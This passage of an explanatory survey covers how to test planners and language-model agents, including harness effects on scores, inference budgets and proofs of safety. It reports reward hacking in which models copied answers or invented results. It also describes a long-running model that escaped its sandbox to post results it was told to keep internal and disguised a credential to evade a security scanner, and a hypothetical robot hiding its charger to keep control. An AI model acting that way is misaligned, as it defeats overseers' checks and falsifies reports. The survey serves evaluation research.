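The planner chooses the glass door. The trusted model scores that plan at −22 and the best plan, the side corridor, at 7, so the planner's *selection regret* is 7 − (−22) = 29 points. If the regret is zero, any errors in the planner's model made no difference to this decision. If every plan scores badly in the trusted model, the problem may lie in how the planner generates candidates.

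Unlike ordinary records, the replay shows what would have happened if the planner had chosen differently. But it doesn't test the objective. At a horizon of 8, a trusted model would also give 9 points for propping the fire door open and 8 for the ordinary round, so propping the door open would have zero regret. Testers who used the robot's own objective to define a bug would even classify the ordinary round as one, because it scores worse than was possible. They need a separate rule, such as "leave fire doors closed". The survey therefore recommends recording whether each candidate breaks a safety constraint, in addition to its reward.

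The trusted model may also share the planner's mistakes, especially if both were built from the same data. The survey recommends the paired-candidate test but found no established version of it in the research it covered.

### What the tests cost

Each planner setting multiplies the number of conditions to test. Five horizons, five search budgets, four sets of weights and three versions of the world model give 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 300 combinations. A run of 300 trials without a failure is enough to show that the failure rate is below about 1%. Testing every combination this way would take 90,000 trials, compared with 300 for a learned policy.

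Testing every pair of values, as NASA did with Remote Agent, reduces the 300 combinations to 25 and the number of trials to 7,500. Offline planning and log reading usually take far fewer resources than trials with a robot, so testers can use them to find the settings where the plan changes and run physical trials only at those settings.

The most effective way to reduce testing is to deploy only one combination of settings. If the robot will always run with a horizon of 7, a budget of 20,000 nodes and one version of its model and objective, most of the trials can use exactly those settings. This works only if something enforces them, because a technician could still raise the horizon to 8 despite the test report. The control software can block startup if the horizon is untested or the model file has been altered. It can also limit the search by nodes instead of seconds, so that a faster processor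 doesn't extend it.

A short search horizon can cause the horizon effect, and a small search budget can make the planner miss a safe plan. A planner with a node limit may also take too long on a slow processor. The survey therefore recommends reporting how often a planner replans and how much delay its tests allowed, since replanning doesn't help if the new plan arrives too late.

Even with a cap on the horizon, a hybrid system's choices can also depend on rewards beyond it. The system's network estimates the value of the situations where the search stops, and that estimate can include rewards from much later. A hybrid that searches only five steps ahead could still prop the fire door open if its network had learned that open fire doors lead to high returns.

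| System | What to vary | What to record | Which assumption remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Starting situations, including unusual ones found by fuzzing; related pairs of situations; each retrained version | Actions and results; whether success was possible; the decision that caused each failure | The network responds to untested situations much as it did to the tested ones |
| Runtime planner | The same situations; horizon, search budget, candidate generation, model version and objective weights, including some combinations | All settings; scores of the best plans of each kind; predicted and real results of chosen plans; broken constraints | The model is accurate for plans that the planner will choose in new situations, the objective and constraints cover what matters, and deployment keeps to the tested settings |
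| Hybrid system | Everything listed for a planner; the search budget down to no search at all; each retrained network | Everything listed for a planner; the network's preferred action before search; its value estimates at the edge of the search | The planner's assumptions hold, and the network's estimates are reliable in the situations that search reaches |

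## How should test results on language-model agents be read?

A language model is a learned policy for writing text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model stays the same from token to token, but its earlier output becomes part of its input, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Writing more text before a decision also allows more computation.

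A language-model *agent* is a language model running inside software that lets it act. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this software the *harness*. It includes the loop that runs the model repeatedly, the tools the model can use, its memory, and the rules for recovering from failures.

Suppose an agent of this kind controls the delivery robot at the junction with the cleaning cart. The model might output "wait" immediately, as the trained network did. Or, before outputting "turn left", it might write that the cart will stay for two more steps, that waiting would leave the parcel short of the door, and that the side corridor reaches the door in three steps. The same learned function produces every token in both answers, but in the second answer the system has compared the predicted results of two plans, as a runtime planner does.

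This assumes that the written comparison affected the action, but the model might have turned left regardless of what it wrote. A tester could change a figure in the comparison and see whether the action changes, much as Bush and colleagues redirected the plans in their Sokoban agent's memory.

### Search by the harness and search by the model

A harness can impose a search on any model. In the simplest method, *best-of-N*, it runs the model N times on the same task, scores the results with a checking program called a *verifier*, and keeps the best. In *tree search*, it branches within a run, asking the model for several possible next steps and continuing from the promising ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) distinguishes both from a third use of computing power, in which the model extends or revises a single line of reasoning.

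Search by the harness can make a modest model much more capable. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model with a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including mathematical proofs and programs for graphics chips. The researchers split the agents into ten collaborating teams of ten and kept the best team's result. This beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one. At equal cost, the small teams beat a frontier model on half of the tasks.

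The researchers explain this with a simple statistical model. Suppose, for illustration, that scores are normally distributed and that separate agents average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 agents will score about 75. If teams of ten average 65 with the same standard deviation, the best of ten teams will score about 80. One team of 100 might average 70, but the harness would have only one result to choose from.

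This is runtime search, because the harness compares alternatives and discards all but one. The alternatives are results that the agents have already produced, so this kind of search is possible when a failed attempt does no harm. A robot can't deliver the same parcel several times and keep the best result. The search also needs a reliable verifier. *ATLAS* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis showing that too much sampling can make answers less accurate, because selection starts to favor answers that score well only because of faults in the scoring. A planner that overrates bad plans has the same problem.

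A model can also learn to search within its own text. Developers train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, and the models learn to write long chains of intermediate steps. In these steps, a model may try one approach, find a mistake and switch to another. It may also follow a single approach from start to finish, so a long chain alone doesn't show that the model compared alternatives.

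When the harness does the searching, testers can read the number of attempts, N, in its code, vary it and inspect the rejected ones. When the model searches instead, nobody has set the number of alternatives, and some may never appear in the text. Testers should therefore evaluate the agent as a system and not only its model, as Xu (2026) recommends in *AI Agent Systems*.

### One model, two scores

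ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, its developer published two headline scores on the same day for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores came from two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

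The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results separate the two influences:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At high effort, changing the harness raised the score by 45 points. The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal with the standard harness, although low effort scored worse there than no effort.

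Neither harness made the model compare plans, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of added search. The gap more likely arose because the model had to reconstruct its reasoning whenever the standard harness discarded it. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows what a customer who uses OpenAI's own features might get, so neither number is the model's "real" score. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a common mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's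 62.7%.

ARC Prize also observed Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. In one maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' movements. Another program checked the predictions against what happened in the game. For other games, Astra wrote search algorithms and planners.

This is runtime search in the full sense, with a world model and code that searches it. A learned policy wrote the planners during the test. Testers would not have seen them if they had studied Astra without a code tool, and no one could have checked the planners' objectives or horizons in advance because the programs didn't exist yet. But testers can read such a program afterward and run it with other settings, which is much harder with a plan inside a network.

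The evidence from play without code is weaker. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This rules out blind trial and error on most levels, but it is consistent with both careful planning and a well-trained sense of how such games tend to work.

Chen and colleagues call dividing credit between the model and the harness an open measurement problem. Until someone solves it, a test result applies only to the combination of model, harness and budget that was tested.

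### What a larger budget changes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied the budget most thoroughly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. When a run's text got too long, the harness replaced the older parts with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as a success if any answer was correct.

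The researchers also asked whether one long run works better than ten runs with a tenth of the tokens each. In the table, ten short runs count as a success if at least one succeeds.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → largest budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
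| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains in the third column varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The gains also depend on the starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% for the two software benchmarks because it starts from 1 million tokens, fewer than evaluators normally use.

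On HealthBench, a single run gained almost nothing from a budget hundreds of times larger, but ten short runs did far better than one long one. The improvement came from the number of independent attempts, which gave the models more chances to produce a good answer. The ten-run score also overstates how well the system would work for a user, because the evaluators counted a success whenever a good answer was among the ten, and a user without the answer key would have to pick it out. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found this gap in ten leading models between producing a good answer and choosing it.

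Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points when it didn't. With feedback, the model could keep guessing until it got one right. The scoring without feedback was also lenient, because a correct answer counted even if the model later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

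The newest models gained least from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better in one long run than in ten short ones. They must have used the extra tokens for something at least as useful as starting afresh, such as building on earlier work, correcting mistakes or comparing plans, but success rates don't show which. The harness had no branching or verifier-guided search, so any search had to happen in the model's own reasoning or in code it ran.

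The token budget has a large effect on results in cybersecurity. AISI measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes 80% of the time. (This isn't the same as a planner's horizon.) AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon of current frontier models on its cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI's earlier work with the company Irregular, reported that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks solved.

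Failure on a test with a small token budget is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. At 50 million tokens, an average run cost only about $10, so a well-funded user could easily exceed a tester's limit. All ten models tested on AISI's main set of cyber tasks were still improving at the largest budget McFadyen and colleagues examined, so even their scores at that budget are lower bounds.

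These studies mostly don't show that larger budgets produce more search. AISI found that the fewest tokens used in any successful run was higher for tasks that take people longer. A large budget therefore helps partly by letting an agent finish the work, just as a bigger battery would let a delivery robot complete longer routes without planning any better.

### Does more computation make agents less safe?

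Extra reasoning can make a model safer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful requests whose parts were scattered through a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high effort. At low effort, the models often put the parts together but failed to recognize that the result was harmful.

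If a company tests a model at high effort and then runs it at low effort to save money, the tests overstate its safety. The finding concerns requests from users, though, so it is weak evidence of what an agent does on its own initiative over a long task.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examined that second problem in 13 models. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. The honest method took about eight steps, but the model found a file that contained the answers and copied them in two steps.

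Rates of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A related model, DeepSeek-V3, had a rate of 0.6%. The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although the two training programs also differed in other ways. Each model received only 40 separate tasks, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's true rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%.

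Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven, and exploits became more common as the chains grew longer. The average rate in the main tasks was 8.1% for chains of five. A model with a constant 1.7% chance of an exploit in each task would reach about the same rate over five tasks. The increase may therefore come from the larger number of tasks alone, without any change in how the model chooses its actions.

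In 72% of the exploit episodes, the model explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning. In one run, it invented its results and described this as a way to submit something valid in the time available. Such text shows that the model had represented the shortcut as a means to an end, but it is weaker evidence of runtime search, since a model can learn in training both to take a shortcut and to justify it. Models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a low rate of cheating on easy tasks doesn't imply a low rate on difficult ones.

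### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when the company's own staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods, the model showed unwanted behavior that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI says it paused access to the model as a result.

In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which said to submit them to a public website. It was running in a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but after about an hour this one found a weakness in the sandbox and made the submission.

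Even when each attempt to get past a barrier is unlikely to work, the number of attempts can explain much of the difference in how often models succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, a model that stops after one attempt gets through 1% of the time, and one that makes 100 independent attempts gets through 63% of the time. Tests of a model that gives up quickly would show almost no escapes, even if its individual attempts were just as likely to work.

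Another incident provides better evidence of goal-directed behavior. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked it. It then disguised its access credential, stating in its reasoning that it did so to keep the scanner from recognizing the credential. The model changed its method to suit the obstacle rather than repeating the same action. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the model compared several plans by their predicted results, so the incident doesn't show runtime search.

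OpenAI identifies two gaps in its earlier safeguards. First, evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods can miss failures that take hours to develop. By the shift bound, tests without such long runs give no upper bound on how often these failures occur. Second, many controls judged one action at a time, so each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something no one would have approved.

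Some of the misbehavior came from forgetting instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember better kept their behavior acceptable for longer. A model that forgets its instructions may break them without pursuing any goal of its own. The new model differed from earlier models in both its training and the length of its runs, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

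The company built new evaluations from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it. It then restored limited access. By the time of the report, several weeks later, it had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

A more serious case soon followed these disclosures. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes a new evaluation based on the incident.

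### Are long failures directed or random?

OpenAI's incidents look like the persistent pursuit of a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer. They gave each question to the same model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

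Suppose an agent writes a program 30 times, and 27 of the programs pass a check while 3 fail. If a failure counts as an error of 1 and a pass as 0, the average error is 0.1. The squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is the remaining 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 90%. If all 30 programs fail, the average error is 1 and all of it is bias, so the error-incoherence is 0%.

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. They split these runs at the median length and found that the longer half was substantially more incoherent, though about equally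 accurate.

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A run that becomes long on its own may do so because something has gone wrong, whereas a larger budget gives the model more room to correct mistakes. Reading the paper as evidence that more computation makes models erratic therefore conflates two separate findings.

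Averaging several answers helped more predictably. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If the error initially consists of 0.2 squared bias and 0.3 variance, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) from 60% to 13%, so most of the remaining error is systematic.

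Hägele and colleagues studied learned policies that imitate search by training networks of different sizes to reproduce the steps of a simple optimizer, a program that moves toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

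They infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This inference goes further than the measurements, which compare separate runs. Suppose an agent escapes from its sandbox in one run out of 100, after an hour of purposeful work. By the calculation used for the failed program, that error is still 99% incoherent. A planner that picks at random among several equally good plans would also vary between runs, while the CoinRun character that always ran right was consistent without planning. Error-incoherence therefore can't be used to distinguish a runtime planner from a learned policy.

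The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe the training objectives matched what people wanted for those tasks. They warn that errors from a badly specified objective, such as reward hacking, could come to dominate as models get more capable.

Variance in behavior also makes it harder to check whether a fix worked. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved, but notes that the model would not necessarily take the same unwanted action each time. If an action recurs in one replay out of five on average, there is an 11% chance that it will not occur in any of ten replays, even if nothing has been fixed.

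## Would today's evaluation methods carry over to AI built around planning?

Evaluators developed many of their current methods on language-model agents, but some researchers expect future AI systems to rely much more on runtime planning. Two parts of these methods might carry over to such systems. One is the *procedure*, in which evaluators choose tasks, run the system in a sandbox, score the results and calculate failure rates. The other is the *inference* they make from a passed test to safety in deployment.

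### The same tests can support different conclusions

Most of the procedure would carry over. A test environment sends observations and receives actions in the same way however the system chooses its actions. The rule of three doesn't depend on the design either. NASA's engineers tested Remote Agent with scenarios, oracles and failure counts in the 1990s, before anyone evaluated a language-model agent.

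Some parts of today's methods would need rebuilding. Evaluators learn what a language model can do partly by varying its prompt, whereas with a planner they would vary the objective. They would lose the written reasoning that showed Thaman how models justified their exploits, although they might gain a log of predicted results. They would also have to keep the system from changing during the tests. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and leading advocate of AI that plans, recommends adjusting the world model whenever a plan doesn't have the predicted outcome. A planner that learns this way changes slightly after every trial, so evaluators would need to restore the same copy each time, and their results would apply only to that copy.

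The inference also carries over as long as deployment, including the planner's settings, matches the tests.

To draw conclusions about untested conditions, evaluators have to assume that behavior generalizes. If a language model refuses a harmful request in 50 wordings, they might assume it will refuse a 51st, because networks tend to respond similarly to similar text. This assumption can fail, but it is a reasonable starting point. It is much weaker when applied to a planner, because a new tool can make another plan possible and change the planner's choice, even if the request is identical. However, evaluators may be able to inspect a planner's model and objective, which could justify conclusions that no test of a language model supports.

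### LeCun's case for safety by design

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, proposes a system with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model starts its predictions from that estimate. A cost module scores the predicted states, with low costs being good. An actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task. The search minimizes

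task cost of the final state + sum of the guardrail costs of every predicted state

The *guardrails* are cost terms for safety, and LeCun makes them immutable so that training can't weaken them. He notes that the procedure is identical to model-predictive control. A more ambitious version plans at several levels, with guardrails at each. For a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport, and lower levels work out how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

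LeCun claims that such systems would be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts them with language models, whose developers rely on fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of good behavior. A fine-tuned model has a learned tendency to behave well, whereas a planner would score every plan it considers against its guardrails.

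He also has an argument for why language models can't be made reliable. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula assumes that e is constant and that no later token can repair a mistake, but reasoning models often correct themselves, and agents now complete tasks that take far more than 10,000 tokens. The same formula would also be a problem for planners, because a world model with a 0.1% chance of error at each step would predict 1,000 steps correctly only 37% of the time. Planners reduce this problem by observing and replanning, which is also a way to repair mistakes.

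The guardrails are a stronger part of LeCun's case. With a single penalty for propping the door open, the delivery robot's designers could only delay the fire-door plan to a longer planning horizon. LeCun's guardrails apply to every predicted state, so the robot would lose g points for *each step* that the door is open. Over H steps, the fire-door plan would be worth (3 − g)(H − 5) points, compared with H for the ordinary round. If g is 2, the ordinary round scores higher at every horizon.

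This result depends on how much the shortcut is worth. If another fire door led to a shortcut worth 5 points per step, the plan would be worth 3(H − 5) points after the same penalty, and the robot would again switch at a horizon of 8. To choose a safe penalty, the designers have to know the most any plan could gain by breaking the rule. They could instead use a hard constraint that rejects every plan with an open fire door, but then the robot needs something safe to do when no plan is acceptable.

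### What a guardrail cannot see

Even a hard constraint applies only to predicted states, so it works only if the world model predicts that the door will be open. LeCun favors models that predict an abstract summary of the scene and leave out details that are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues point out that a summary can contain enough information for the task but too little for safety. Two situations may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. If the robot's summary leaves out wedges because they rarely affect deliveries, a guardrail can't respond to them.

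Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module with a hard-wired *intrinsic cost*, which covers immediate problems such as damage or a broken rule, and a trainable *critic*, which predicts future values of that cost. Beyond the planning horizon, safety therefore depends on a learned estimate, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. For example, the critic in the CoinRun experiment gave its highest estimates when the character was against a wall.

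LeCun's claim thus needs two generalization assumptions: that the guardrails cover the harms that matter, and that the world model correctly predicts whether the chosen plans will break them. A run of trials with no broken guardrail is weak evidence for either, because in many of the trials the best plan may have been safe even without guardrails. Testers can check by running the planner offline on the same situations with the guardrails removed. If its choice changes in only 12 of 3,000 trials, the guardrails affected only those 12 choices.

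Nobody can yet run such tests on the complete system that LeCun describes. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He founded AMI Labs, which secured $1.03 billion in seed funding, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the project starts with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months. LeCun gave no definite date for the first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

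In *Real World. Real Intelligence*, AMI Labs promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails", for uses including industrial process control and healthcare. It gives no test results, so for now the safety claim is mainly an argument about the design. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that preprints from LeCun's circle showed current models to be brittle.

### Are planners easier to inspect?

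Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022) argues that LeCun's design would be much easier to understand than a learned policy. If people can interpret the states in the planner's world model, they can check its plans and block any that lead to catastrophic outcomes. They can also see that the planner chose each action because it predicted a low cost. With a learned policy, they would have to infer the reason from the activity of a network.

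NASA's engineers found Remote Agent's boundary times by reading its model, without waiting for a failure, which is a strong argument for a planner with an explicit model.

A learned world model may be less readable. One commenter on Vendrov's essay called the world model "a big old pile of vectors" and doubted that dividing the system into modules would make interpretation easier. Another commenter thought interpretation would be extraordinarily hard with this design and even harder with others. Vendrov himself asks how separate the modules would stay, since training might shift some of the decision-making into the world model or configurator.

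Zhu describes designs in which this separation is already disappearing. A policy predicts actions and a world model predicts observations, but both predictions follow from a single joint distribution, and *world-action models* learn them together. If such a network has learned to treat glass as open space, it may propose a route through a glass door and also predict that the route is clear.

Checking plans is also less reliable when the planner can try again after a rejection. Suppose the checker, the program that interprets the predicted states, overlooks 1% of dangerous plans, and the planner's 50 best plans are all dangerous. If the system stops and calls a person after the first rejection, a dangerous plan gets through 1% of the time. If it keeps submitting its next-best plan, and the checker's mistakes are independent, one gets through 39% of the time. People who rely on inspection assume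 that the checker stays accurate on plans that reach it after many rejections. To support this assumption, they would have to test it on such plans as well as on randomly chosen ones.

Vendrov thinks AI built around planning would need at least as much testing, even if it were easier to inspect. He expects the system's safety to emerge from interactions between its modules, so designers couldn't predict it. That makes simulation tests and *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures, more important. He compares this to self-driving cars, which need enormous amounts of testing even though engineers can understand each component. Safety would also depend heavily on the people who deploy a planner, since they decide how much power it has, how far ahead it plans and how carefully anyone checks the plans. He suggests that each additional nine of reliability, such as going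 from 99% to 99.9%, might cost ten times as much as the last.

### Byrnes's objection to the costs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of LeCun's picture of how advanced AI might work. His objection is that nobody knows how to write the cost function. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, responds to the 2022 paper in which LeCun set out the design. His argument runs as follows:

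1. The system looks for plans that minimize its intrinsic cost over the long run, so the intrinsic cost determines what it pursues.
2. LeCun suggests including equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. A capable planner could often reduce these costs by gaining control over its situation, for example by making sure that it can always recharge itself.
3. Removing these three terms wouldn't be enough. The system may need curiosity in order to learn, and control is also useful for goals that people do want, such as designing a better solar cell.
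4. The intrinsic cost therefore has to make human welfare matter for its own sake. LeCun's paper offers only brief suggestions, such as a lower cost when the system perceives joy in nearby people.
5. The obvious ways of carrying out these suggestions would probably fail when the planner searched for low-cost plans.

The delivery robot illustrates the second step. Suppose it loses 50 points if its battery goes flat, and its world model predicts a 10% chance that the staff will forget to charge it. The expected loss is 5 points. If the robot can eliminate that risk by hiding the charger where only it can reach, and would lose 4 points in late deliveries by doing so, it will hide the charger. In a building where the predicted chance is 5%, the expected loss is 2.5 points, so the robot leaves the charger alone and tests there would show no sign of the plan.

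Byrnes imagines that engineers could build the cost term for human joy by having people rate video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, training a network to predict the ratings, and then freezing that network inside the cost module. The rating network would then have to generalize to scenes unlike those that people rated, and the critic would have to accurately predict the future costs of plans unlike any the system has tried.

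The planner's search makes both problems worse, because it tends to pick plans whose costs these functions underestimate. In one of Byrnes's examples, the system edits films of happy people and finds that certain strange textures get extremely good ratings. Making the network immutable prevents training from corrupting it, but also preserves its errors.

Byrnes allows that the problem may be solvable. Most people have some concern for others, so some mechanism in the brain must produce it, and he has worked for years to find a version for AI. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to his essay, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address Byrnes's objections.

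How serious the objection is depends on what the planner does. Byrnes is concerned with systems that could carry out scientific research at a human level. AMI's first planned uses include industrial process control, where engineers can state a cost such as keeping a tank below a certain temperature. A controller whose only actions are valve settings can't persuade anyone to recharge it. LeCun's approach could therefore work well in a factory even if Byrnes is right about more general systems. A safe record in factories would be weak evidence about those systems, because factory use wouldn't test whether anyone can specify human welfare as a cost.

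### Why good behavior in language models may not transfer

In *Foom & Doom*, two essays from 2025, Byrnes gives another reason for caution. A language model learns to predict what people write, and those predictions become its output. If it predicts that a person would reply politely, it replies politely. A planner that modeled people equally well would instead use its predictions as information for its search. It might predict exactly what a considerate person would do next, but it would act considerately only if doing so served its objective.

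On this view, evaluations of language models partly measure habits that the models picked up from human text. A planner that learned mostly from its own cost functions would lack those habits. Evaluators could still use the same tasks and scoring methods, but good results for language models would give them little reason to trust the planner.

The contrast is less sharp for current models, because developers train many of them extensively with reinforcement learning after training them on text. If reinforcement learning encourages exploits, as Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests, language models may lose some of the reassuring habits as they learn more from rewards. Evidence of failures may transfer to planners better than evidence of good behavior. If a language model exploits a fault in a score, a planner's search could find the same fault.

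The opposing view, that confidence gained from language models transfers to planners, assumes that good behavior comes from something both kinds of system share. Researchers could test this by giving a planner and a language model the same tasks, including some in which the planner gains by breaking a norm that its objective leaves out. If the planner followed such norms anyway, that would be evidence against Byrnes's argument.

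### Proofs about an explicit model

Some researchers want to use proof in place of much of what is now inferred from tests. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

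A proof can cover every situation in the model, including ones no tester has thought of. For the delivery robot, a verifier might prove that every plan the controller is allowed to carry out has at most a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone. Behavioral tests would need about 3 million independent trials without a collision to support the same limit, and the result would apply only to the test distribution.

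The proof holds for the real building only as far as the model is accurate. Let δ be the proven limit on the probability of harm in the model. Let ε be the largest total variation distance, for any situation and action, between the model's prediction for the next step and what really happens. Over H steps,

real probability of harm ≤ δ + H · ε

If δ is one in a million, ε is 0.01% and H is 1,000, the limit is just over 10%. Nearly all of that comes from possible errors in the model, so a proof a thousand times stronger would hardly lower the limit.

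Testers therefore have to assume that the planner's model stays accurate in untested situations, rather than that the system's behavior generalizes to them. This can be an improvement. Engineers can measure how a robot's stopping distance depends on its speed and the floor's friction, and physics gives them good reason to trust that relationship for plans nobody has tried. But they have no comparable law for how a visitor will react to a robot in a dark corridor.

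Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a general version of this objection. He argued that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and that many of the most worrying harms, such as the effects of a new virus on the human body, are too complex to model accurately enough. Scale makes even software hard to model. Havelund and colleagues' hand-built model covered only one part of Remote Agent's executive, and the deadlock in flight occurred in a different part.

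Designers can partly avoid the accuracy problem with a cautious model. Instead of predicting where a person will walk, the model could allow for movement in any direction at up to 2 meters per second. A proof based on this model covers every path a person might take at up to that speed. But if the robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop, it has to start stopping when someone is 3 meters away, so it could never pass anyone in a normal corridor.

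The specification also has to be right. "Don't touch anyone" is easy to specify, but "don't harm anyone" raises Byrnes's problem again. A verifier would approve the fire-door plan if the specification didn't mention fire doors.

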